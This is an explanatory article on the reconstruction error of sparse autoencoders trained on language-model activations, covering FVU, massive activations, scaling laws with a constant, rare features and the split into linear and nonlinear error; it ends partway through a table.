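# Dark matter: what sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

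## Sparse autoencoders, their errors and the name "dark matter"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each state, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions match something a person can name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found some for the Golden Gate Bridge, transit infrastructure and security flaws in code. Researchers call the difference between the original state and the sum the SAE error, or "dark matter", after the mass that astronomers infer but cannot see. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the error itself.

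### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each point in the stack, it holds a vector for each token, called the activation. SAEs often take their input from the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. In Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, each layer adds two vectors to the stream. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The stream therefore accumulates the work of all earlier layers, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, while the output of an attention or MLP block contains only that block's contribution.

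In this literature, a feature is a property that the model represents, such as a text being in French. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of directions, $x \approx \sum_j f_j w_j$, where $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j$ measures how strongly the feature is present. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the essential part of the hypothesis is that features combine by addition and intensify by scaling. A feature could follow both rules and still occupy several dimensions. The days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, may be such a feature.

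Under the superposition hypothesis, a model also represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A $d$-dimensional space can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength $t$, measuring the activation along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature exactly. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, as if no feature were present. Superposition works as long as few features are active at once, and SAEs rely on the same sparsity to find the directions.

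### The autoencoder and its error

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns the activation $x$ into a list $z$ of mostly zero values, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is an activation function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its dictionary direction is one column of $W_{dec}$, and the number of latents is the width of the SAE. A latent belongs to the SAE and a feature to the model, and training may or may not bring the two into line. The training procedure minimizes

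$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + S(z),$$

in which the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and $S$ penalizes dense use of the latents.

SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. Templeton and colleagues used a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the latent values. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a latent's value only where it exceeds a learned threshold, and its penalty grows with the number of active latents. The L0 is the average number of active latents per token, which is $k$ for a TopK SAE.

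The SAE error is the vector $e = x - \hat{x}$. Take an activation $x = (4, 3, 1)$ and a dictionary of width four, with the directions $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, -0.8)$. Suppose all offsets are zero and the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with $x$. The scores are 4, 3, 5 and 1. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ keeps only the latent that scored 5, so the reconstruction is $5 \times (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (4, 3, 0)$ and the error is $(0, 0, 1)$. The squared length of the error is 1 and that of the activation is 26, so the SAE leaves 1/26, or about 3.8%, of the squared norm unexplained.

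To judge an SAE over a whole dataset, researchers use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over tokens. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 1. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at widths of about 1, 4 and 34 million. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance, which puts the FVU at 0.35 or below. Width can overstate what an SAE uses. About 65% of the latents in the widest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they did not fire once in a sample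 of 10 million tokens.

An SAE's total FVU can also be near zero when its errors are large in most directions, if one direction holds most of the variance. This happens in many language models because they produce a few enormous activation values. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the total FVU is $w_1$ times the FVU along that direction plus $(1 - w_1)$ times the FVU everywhere else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, $w_1$ is about 0.999, so the FVU outside the dominant direction has a weight of about 0.001. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

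The error matters whenever researchers put an SAE's output back into the model. If they change the latents from $z$ to $z'$ to see what one of them does, and insert only the edited reconstruction, they also delete $e$. The measured effect then mixes the edit with the damage from the missing error. Lamsiyah and colleagues' remedy is to add the error back, which makes the new activation $x + W_{dec}(z' - z)$. The measured effect then comes only from the edit, but the model still runs partly on a vector that nobody has interpreted. The same happens in the study of circuits, which are graphs of the features and connections through which a model carries out a task. An error node in such a graph represents the SAE error, so that the graph still accounts for the model's full activations.

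### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Olah used the phrase in July 2024 for features that are too rare for SAEs to find. The short post "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", in the same Anthropic update, starts from an SAE that had extracted 13 million features from Claude, some of which stood for neighborhoods of San Francisco. Claude also has information about small coffee shops in the city and can answer questions about which streets intersect. Olah supposes that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. That suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, or more than a billion, each correspondingly rarer in the training text. Similarly, Claude can identify Chris Olah, but the SAE was a long way from producing a "Chris Olah" feature. Models may also have features for individual memorized passages, which could be very numerous and hardly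 ever active.

On this view, the great majority of features could be rare. Each rare feature matters less because it seldom comes up, and features below some frequency may be impossible to extract in practice. Olah compares SAEs to telescopes. The earliest showed only the brightest stars, which represent the most common and important features. Better ones show fainter stars, but much of the sky may stay dark. Olah leaves open whether some variant of the method could be orders of magnitude more efficient and so extract rarer features.

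Anthropic asked readers to treat these posts like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The argument's weakness is that it infers the number of features from what Claude can answer, but a model could represent an intersection by activating the features of two streets together, with no feature for the intersection itself. That explanation is harder to apply to a coffee shop or a person, since neither is an obvious combination of things the SAE had already found.

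Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used the term in Olah's sense and tested a way to capture rare concepts without widening the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues had observed that a concept which occurs once in a billion tokens may require an SAE with a billion latents. Muhamed, Diab and Smith instead fine-tuned an existing SAE of 16,384 latents on text from a single field. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a general web corpus. They then checked, for words of different frequency, whether at least one latent strongly promoted the word. The specialized SAE covered clearly more of the rare words, many of them physics terms, than the same SAE fine-tuned on the general corpus. So a general dictionary misses features that an SAE can learn from the right data, at least at this modest width. The experiment does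 not measure how much of the SAE error those features account for.

Engels and colleagues, writing three months after Olah, use "dark matter" to mean all the variance in the activations that the SAE leaves unexplained, whatever its origin. This can include Olah's rare features. If the dictionary has no latent for a coffee shop, the coffee shop's direction ends up in the error each time the model activates it, except for any part captured by a related latent, such as one for the neighborhood. The error can also contain things that are not features.

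The two meanings also refer to different quantities. Olah's is about the number of features, and many features need not account for much variance. Suppose that a missing feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $s$, and that no other latent stands in for it. Its absence adds about $p s^2$ to the mean squared error, which is negligible for a feature that appears once in a billion tokens. A billion such features with nearly perpendicular directions would average about one active feature per token, so missing them all would add about as much error as missing a single feature that is always on. An SAE can therefore miss a vast number of features and still have a small error. Nor does a large error prove that any features are missing.

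The term has since spread to other quantities. Shi and colleagues found it used for the share of influence in a circuit graph that runs through error nodes, and for the number of prompts for which an analysis yields a satisfying explanation. Neither quantity can be converted into a fraction of variance.

### What the error may contain

Engels and colleagues name three possible components of the error. One is absent features, which are features of the model that have no latent in the dictionary, including Olah's rare features. There should be fewer of them as the dictionary grows, if the added latents learn new features instead of splitting old ones more finely.

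The dense component is any part of the activation that is not a sum of a few active directions. Engels and colleagues allow for it by adopting a weaker form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which only some of what a model represents is linear and sparse. The rest could be noise or information that the model stores nonlinearly. They assume that an SAE restricted to a few active latents cannot reproduce this component, however wide the SAE is.

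Introduced error comes from the SAE itself. The dictionary has a latent for the feature, but the latent's direction is slightly off or its value is wrong. The L1 penalty is a known cause, because it lowers latent values even when the directions are right. In the example above, if the active latent were 4.5 instead of 5, the reconstruction would be $(3.6, 2.7, 0)$, the error would be $(0.4, 0.3, 1)$, and the unexplained share of the squared norm would rise from 3.8% to 4.8%.

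Features that occupy several dimensions are harder to classify this way. An SAE can cover a curved feature with many latents, each responding to one stretch of the curve, as Shi and colleagues describe. The gap between the curve and the nearest latents then becomes part of the error, and it could count as either absent features or introduced error.

Researchers cannot tell from a single error vector what caused it. The vector $(0, 0, 1)$ in the example could be a rare feature that points along the third axis and has no latent, or it could equally be noise. The model may also have written just one feature, in the direction of $(4, 3, 1)$, for which the SAE learned a direction about 11 degrees off. The remedies differ: a wider dictionary for the rare feature, a separate channel for dense information if the model uses what looks like noise, and better training for the misplaced direction. To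 tell the cases apart, researchers have to look for regularities across many thousands of errors. Engels and colleagues began by asking how much of the error is a linear function of the activation.

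## How large the error is and how it changes with dictionary width

The size of the SAE error depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with the same recipe on a range of language models and found that total FVU, the usual measure, ranged from 0.04% to 6.7%, a 180-fold spread. When they excluded the direction along which each model's activations vary most, the FVUs rose to about 12% to 33%, a roughly threefold spread.

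### Massive activations and content FVU

Researchers call the enormous values behind this effect massive activations. They appear in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first position in the text. MLPs in early layers produce them, and they act as attention sinks, drawing the model's attention to those tokens largely regardless of the input. Variance grows with the square of a value, so a few such tokens can determine the direction in which a whole dataset's activations vary most, called the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. In GPT-2, it accounted for 97% even though only 1.4% of tokens had unusually large norms.

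The formula that splits the total FVU between the dominant direction and the rest follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Any error vector is the sum of a part $e_1$ along PC1 and a part $e_\perp$ perpendicular to it, so $\|e\|^2 = \|e_1\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2$. The variance of the activations splits in the same way, into $V_1$ along PC1 and $V_\perp$ in all other directions, with $V = V_1 + V_\perp$. Therefore

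$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_1\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e_\perp\|^2}{V} = \frac{V_1}{V}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_1\|^2}{V_1} + \frac{V_\perp}{V}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_\perp\|^2}{V_\perp},$$

or, with $w_1 = V_1/V$ for PC1's share of the variance,

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{PC1} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content}.$$

Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance" and the unexplained fraction of it "content FVU". Training penalizes errors along PC1 the most, and in these SAEs they made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Neglecting them gives $\mathrm{FVU}_{content} \approx \mathrm{FVU}_{total}/(1 - w_1)$, where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the total variance.

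For the Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs described earlier, the total FVU was 0.00037 and $1 - w_1$ was 0.00112. Dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.33, which matches the measured content FVU of 33.0%. The usual score understated the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890. The same calculation applies to other models, with smaller factors where PC1 is less dominant:

| Model | Variance on PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
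|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 890 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Total FVU is unreliable for ranking SAEs. Of the models in the table, Qwen has the smallest total error but the largest content error.

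Delisle and Tan used small dictionaries, TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ and a width of four times the activation's dimension, which is 3,072 latents for GPT-2 and 14,336 for Qwen. They trained them on 5 million tokens from Wikipedia articles, so wider SAEs trained on more data could probably lower the percentages. The SAEs still left much less of the variance unexplained than PCA with the same number of coefficients. Keeping the 64 largest principal components after PC1 left 54% of GPT-2's content variance unexplained, and choosing the best 64 components separately for each token left 36%.

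Massive activations also use up latents. On tokens with very large norms, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen SAEs had directions partly aligned with PC1. Ordinary tokens used only one to three such latents in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B but 27 in Qwen, which probably explains some of Qwen's large content error. Training with PC1 removed reduced that error by a third.

The effect of this problem on published figures depends on how the developers processed the activations. Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was typically 2.1 times total FVU in Gemma Scope 2, Google's SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. One SAE for the middle of Gemma-3-1B had a total FVU of 12.4% and a content FVU of 27.4%. In several other public collections, the typical ratio was only 1.02 to 1.05. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, for instance, scale every activation to the same length before encoding it,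 so a huge activation counts no more than any other. For the same dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 with this scaling and 10.9 without it.

In some models, ignoring the first token is enough to stop PC1 from dominating the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% because massive activations also occur later in the text.

### Width and the power law with a constant

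A wider dictionary lowers the content FVU, but slowly. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs with $k = 64$, Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 17.6% of the content variance unexplained at 1,536 latents, 14.9% at 3,072 and 13.1% at 6,144. Doubling $k$ at 3,072 latents helped more than doubling the width, lowering the figure to 11.3%. Among much wider public dictionaries, going from about 32,000 to 128,000 latents lowers the content FVU from 18.2% to 15.1% in OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. In a public collection for Llama-3.1-8B, the same step lowers it from 37.8% to 32.5% at a middle layer, with slightly more active latents.

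In 2024, researchers began to describe this decline with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict an SAE's loss from the resources put into it. Templeton and colleagues reported in May that the loss, including the sparsity penalty, fell roughly as a power of the computing budget. A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, looked at reconstruction error alone. They trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They scaled each activation to unit length and divided the mean squared error by the error from always predicting the mean, so their loss $L$ is an FVU on which massive activations have little influence. For width $n$ and $k$ active latents, they fitted

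$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, (0.017 \,+\, 0.042 \ln k)\ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}.$$

For a fixed $k$, the formula reduces to $L = A\,n^{-a} + B$. The first term is a power law, which shrinks by the same factor every time the width doubles. The second is a constant that does not depend on the width. At $k = 50$, the fitted numbers give $A \approx 1.68$, $a \approx 0.18$ and $B \approx 0.19$, and the formula then predicts the following losses, of which the last lies far beyond the widths that Gao and colleagues trained:

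| Width | Power-law term | Constant | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 1 million | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 16.8 million | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

With an exponent of 0.18, the dictionary has to grow about 46-fold to halve the power-law term. At 16.8 million latents, the constant makes up 70% of the predicted error. Allowing more active latents lowers the constant only a little, from 0.20 at $k = 32$ to 0.18 at $k = 128$. The formula applies only when $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activation. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error, and that their error falls more slowly as the SAE gets wider.

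The formula fitted their data substantially better with the constant than without it, which they had not expected. A large enough dictionary could have a direction close to every possible activation and reconstruct each one with a single latent, so the error must eventually go to zero. The formula therefore describes the widths they measured but cannot hold for arbitrarily large dictionaries.

They tentatively suggested that activations contain components with varying degrees of structure, and that an SAE learns the less structured ones more slowly. At the extreme, part of an activation could be pure noise. To see how noise would behave, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random Gaussian vectors and found an exponent of 0.04, against about 0.26 for GPT-2 activations of similar dimension. With these exponents, a tenfold increase in width removes 45% of the error on GPT-2 but only 9% on noise.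 Over a limited range of widths, a term that declines so slowly is hard to tell from a constant. Noise could therefore produce the observed curve, but the experiment is not direct evidence that GPT-4's activations contain noise. Dense information that the model uses might be just as hard for an SAE to learn.

The GPT-4 formula came from a single layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection. They divided each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation and left out the highest and lowest 5% of tokens. Most of the 68 layers share only two SAE widths with the others. Two widths are too few to fit both a power law and an added constant, so they fitted a power law alone. With 50 active latents, the exponent was high at the first layers, fell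 to a minimum in the middle, and rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through the model.

At that depth, the exponent was within about 0.03 of the 0.18 from GPT-4. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the GPT-4 fit includes a constant, which flattens the curve. Fitting the same curve without a constant gives a lower exponent. For the values the GPT-4 formula gives at widths of 16,384 and 65,536, the apparent exponent without a constant is only 0.10.

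Six layers had enough widths for a fit with a constant, and adding the constant changed the exponent a lot. At the three such layers in Gemma 2 2B, the exponent rose from between 0.12 and 0.23 to between 0.38 and 0.40. So these three layers differed mainly in the size of the constant, and the remaining error shrank at almost the same rate. Zaher and colleagues compared this formula with three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws, which better matches the idea that an SAE learns different components at different speeds. The formula with a constant scored best at five of the six layers. But their criterion penalizes extra parameters, so a sum whose second power law has a very small exponent could fit about as well and still score worse.

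Incomplete training is another possible cause of the flattening. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs until the loss stopped improving, except the widest, for which they lacked the computing time. In Gemma Scope, training grew more slowly than width, which left the widest dictionaries furthest from convergence. At the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the SAE with 128,000 latents had a higher error than the one with 16,000 at the same sparsity. Zaher and colleagues discarded measurements that broke the expected pattern, about 9% of the total at the six layers. Most of these came from dictionaries with roughly half a million or a million latents. Milder undertraining could still have affected the remaining data and raised the fitted constants. Zaher and colleagues attribute part of the constant to the curved shapes along which activations lie.

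Engels and colleagues also fitted a power law plus a constant to the error of SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. As the width grew, the part of the error that no linear function of the activation predicts stayed roughly flat, so almost all the improvement came from the linearly predictable part.

### Rare concepts and width

Part of the slow improvement could come from features that a dictionary is still too small to include. Templeton and colleagues tested how a concept's frequency affects its chance of getting a latent. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase naming it, then selected the five latents most active on the last token. The model described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. They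 estimated frequency by counting how often the concept's name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data.

Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In each of the three SAEs, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live (not dead) latents. The widest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence per 12 million tokens. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves showing the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

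An SAE therefore needs about ten times as many live latents to represent a concept that is ten times rarer. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples, the SAE also needs about ten times as much training text. In practice, the width had to grow even faster, because a larger share of latents were dead in wider dictionaries. From the narrowest of the three SAEs to the widest, the width grew 32-fold, but the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold.

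The widest dictionary was still far from complete. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

A simple calculation shows how such gaps could slow the decline of the error. Suppose that a model has a billion features of equal strength, that the $n$-th most common is active with a frequency proportional to $1/n$, and that the SAE learns them perfectly in order of frequency. This $1/n$ pattern is Zipf's law, which holds roughly for words, and Templeton and colleagues suggest that it may be connected with their result. Once the SAE has learned the $N$ most common features, the remaining error is proportional to $\ln(10^9/N)$. A dictionary with a million latents would leave about 32% of the variance unexplained, and one with ten million about 22%. Each tenfold increase in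 width removes the same 11 percentage points, until every feature has a latent. Absent features could therefore keep the error substantial at any practical width, even without noise. These percentages depend entirely on the assumptions, and the equal strengths in particular are a guess.

However, a concept without its own latent may add little to the error. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. Their count includes only latents that respond specifically to one concept, so it does not measure how well the SAE reconstructs the activation when that concept appears.

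The cause of the frequency effect is also uncertain, because the SAEs' training text was very similar to Claude's. The same concepts are rare in both, so either the SAE had too few examples or Claude itself never formed a clear feature. The physics experiment by Muhamed, Diab and Smith suggests that the SAE's data is at least part of the reason, since an SAE of the same width learned more rare terms from specialized text.

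### Tokens with large errors

If wider dictionaries improved mainly by adding latents for rare concepts, the gains should be uneven. A token that involves a newly learned concept would improve sharply, and most others would hardly change. Engels and colleagues tested how closely the errors of a larger SAE follow those of a smaller one, token by token. They used the SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents and compared every smaller dictionary with every larger one. For each pair, they looked for the single number $c$ that makes

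$$\|e_{large}(x)\|^2 \approx c\,\|e_{small}(x)\|^2$$

as accurate as possible across all tokens. Suppose that the smaller SAE's squared errors on three tokens are 10, 20 and 40, and that $c$ is 0.8. The predictions for the larger SAE are then 8, 16 and 32.

This rule explained most of the variation in the larger SAE's errors. It became less accurate as the difference in width grew, but remained good overall. The larger SAE therefore reduces the error by a similar proportion on most tokens, and the hardest tokens for the small SAE are still the hardest for the larger one. Researchers can use a small SAE to find contexts that a much larger one will reconstruct poorly, without training the larger one.

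The result is evidence against the idea that most of the large errors come from concepts just below the frequency threshold, since a wider dictionary would then eliminate many of them. It is compatible with a long tail of much rarer features that none of the dictionaries had learned, and also with dense components. The test compares only the lengths of the errors, so two SAEs with equally large errors could be leaving out parts of an activation that point in different directions. Engels and colleagues also did not divide the error by the length of the activation in this test, so a token may have a large error in both SAEs just because its activation is large.

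Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and suggested that the residual stream contains more features when there is more context. A TopK SAE can use only $k$ latents however many features are present, so more of a later token's activation would end up in the error. The first token has a very small relative error in GPT-2 because its activation is more than ten times as long as the others at most layers. Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of each text to keep position from influencing their results, so the pattern they found across widths does not come from the easy tokens at the start.

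The error also varies with depth, and how it varies differs between models. In GPT-2, the relative error grows from layer to layer and falls only in the last two. In Gemma 2, Zaher and colleagues found that it peaks in the middle layers, dips, and then rises sharply at the end. This pattern was nearly the same on web pages and Wikipedia articles, and allowing more active latents lowered the error without changing the pattern.

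Text unlike the training data also often produces larger errors. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, studied this with a small version of GPT-2 that they trained on simple, machine-written children's stories without typos. The model read the text letter by letter, so a misspelling could not change how words split into tokens. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on the same stories, then put one typo in each of a growing share of the words. With a typo in every word, the SAE at layer 6 used nearly 30% more distinct latents per story than on clean text.

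Suresh and colleagues combined the reconstruction error and the activity of unusual latents into one score. It averaged 568.7 on text with typos in half the words and 527.9 on the same text without typos. Because the score mixes the two quantities, the 8% increase does not show how much the error alone grew. They used ReLU SAEs, in which the number of active latents can rise when an input is unusual. A TopK SAE keeps that number fixed, so typos would probably increase its error more. Both the model and the SAEs were trained only on clean stories, so it is unclear whether the typos led the model to produce a new kind of activation or the SAEs merely lacked latents for misspelled words.

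Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on GPT-2 activations after removing those with a norm more than ten times the median. GPT-2 had produced such activations throughout its own training, so only the SAE had been trained without them. On ordinary tokens, the SAE did as well as one trained on all the activations, with a content FVU of 13.4% against 13.6%. When the test text included the very large activations, the total FVU rose to 353%, which means that the squared error was about three and a half times that of always predicting the mean. The removed activations came from a small minority of tokens, about 1.4% by the norm cutoff that Delisle and Tan used elsewhere for GPT-2.

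## Regressions that predict the error from the activation

A linear function of the activation can predict much of an SAE's error. Engels and colleagues showed this with two regressions, one for the length of the error and one for the error vector itself. They studied Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Their most detailed results come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

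### The two regressions

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the researchers ran the model on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted the regressions on a random 150,000 of these and scored them on the other 97,000. An activation in this model has 3,584 entries, so for each number predicted there were about 42 training examples per coefficient, enough to make overfitting unlikely. Because the split was random, tokens from the same texts ended up in both sets, so the scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on new texts.

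The first regression predicts the squared length of the error from a weighted sum of the activation's entries:

$$\|e(x)\|^2 \approx a^\top x + a_0.$$

The second predicts the whole error vector with a matrix $B$ and an offset $c$:

$$e(x) \approx Bx + c.$$

The score is $R^2$, the fraction of the target's variance that the prediction explains. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0.

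| Target | $R^2$, most SAEs | $R^2$, Gemma 2 9B layer 20 | With more latents | With higher L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the error | 70–95% | 86–95% | falls | rises |
| Error vector | 15–72% | 30–72% | falls | falls |

The paper's abstract gives simpler figures: about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm can be predicted from the activation. These figures fit typical SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For example, about half of the error is predictable for an SAE with 16,384 latents, of which about 60 are active per token. Wide SAEs with many active latents are closer to the bottom of the range.

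The result for the length is surprising because a squared length is not a linear function of a vector. Engels and colleagues attribute it to errors that consist mostly of nearly perpendicular features, few of which are active at once.

They also checked whether something simpler than the full activation could predict the length of the error. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, they tried the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's loss. At most layers, especially the later ones, all four did much worse than the activation. So the tokens that are hard for both small and large SAEs are not just those with large activations. In the first few layers, the token's identity predicted the error's length better than the activation did, probably because these layers process each token mostly on its own.

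### Linear and nonlinear error

The linear error is the prediction $\hat{e} = Bx + c$, and the nonlinear error is the remainder, $e - \hat{e}$. To measure the remainder against the whole activation, Engels and colleagues add the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction and compute what is still unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{nonlinear} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + \hat{e}\big).$$

If $R^2_e$ is the share of the total error variance that the regression explains, and the error averages zero, this equals

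$$\mathrm{FVU}_{nonlinear} = \mathrm{FVU}\,(1 - R^2_e).$$

Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.25 and the regression explains half of the error variance. Then FVU$_{nonlinear}$ is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$, and the linear error accounts for the other 0.125.

Engels and colleagues compute an $R^2$ for each entry of the error vector and report the plain average, so an entry with tiny errors counts as much as one with large errors. Shi and colleagues caution that this average need not equal the share of total error variance explained. For example, if an error has two entries with variances 9 and 1 and $R^2$ values 0.8 and 0.2, the average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the regression explains $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 1 = 7.4$ out of 10, or 74%. With an FVU of 0.25, FVU$_{nonlinear}$ would then be 0.065 instead of the 0.125 implied by the average. Rotating the axes also changes the plain average but not the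 share of total variance explained. "About half" is therefore an average across entries, and the share for the error as a whole could be higher or lower.

A dominant direction in the activations affects the scale of FVU$_{nonlinear}$ but hardly changes the linear share of the error. Almost none of the error in Delisle and Tan's SAEs lay along PC1, so excluding PC1 would raise FVU$_{nonlinear}$ by about the same factor as it raised the total FVU, 3.3 for Gemma 2 9B. The factor is probably smaller for Engels and colleagues' data, because they dropped the early tokens. It is the same for every SAE at a given layer, so it cannot create or hide a trend with SAE width.

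The nonlinear error also has a second description, in terms of the SAE's output. Let $L[\cdot]$ stand for the best linear prediction from $x$. Since $x$ predicts itself perfectly, $L[e] = x - L[\hat{x}]$, and therefore

$$e - L[e] = (x - \hat{x}) - (x - L[\hat{x}]) = L[\hat{x}] - \hat{x}.$$

The nonlinear error is the part of the reconstruction that is not a linear function of the activation, with the sign reversed. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the reconstruction predicts about half of the nonlinear error, but warned that this result may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction.

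FVU$_{nonlinear}$ is a poor measure of SAE quality because it can go up as an SAE improves. An SAE that always returned the mean activation would have a perfectly linear error, with an $R^2$ of 1 and an FVU$_{nonlinear}$ of 0. A perfect SAE would also have an FVU$_{nonlinear}$ of 0, so the value has to rise and then fall between these extremes.

### How the two parts change with width

The main finding is that FVU$_{nonlinear}$ stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows at fixed L0, which Engels and colleagues observed in the middle layers. A wider SAE has a smaller error, but the regression explains a smaller share of it, and the two effects almost exactly cancel. In the example above, suppose that a wider dictionary lowers the FVU from 0.25 to 0.20. If FVU$_{nonlinear}$ stays at 0.125, the linear error falls from 0.125 to 0.075 and $R^2_e$ from 0.5 to 0.375. Raising L0 does reduce FVU$_{nonlinear}$.

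The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. In a short passage of text, the linear error generally became shorter as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same length.

They then extrapolated to dictionaries that nobody has trained. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the total error as

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317},$$

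where $n$ is the width. Engels and colleagues drew a horizontal line for FVU$_{nonlinear}$, which lies below the curve's limit of 0.186. This divides the error into three parts. The part that shrinks with width represents absent features, the gap between the limit and the horizontal line is linear error that would remain at any width, and everything below the line is nonlinear error.

The following table gives rough sizes if we assume that half the error of the SAE with 16,384 latents is linear, which puts FVU$_{nonlinear}$ at about 0.155, and that this value never changes.

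| Width | Fitted FVU | Linear error | Linear share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.155 | 50% |
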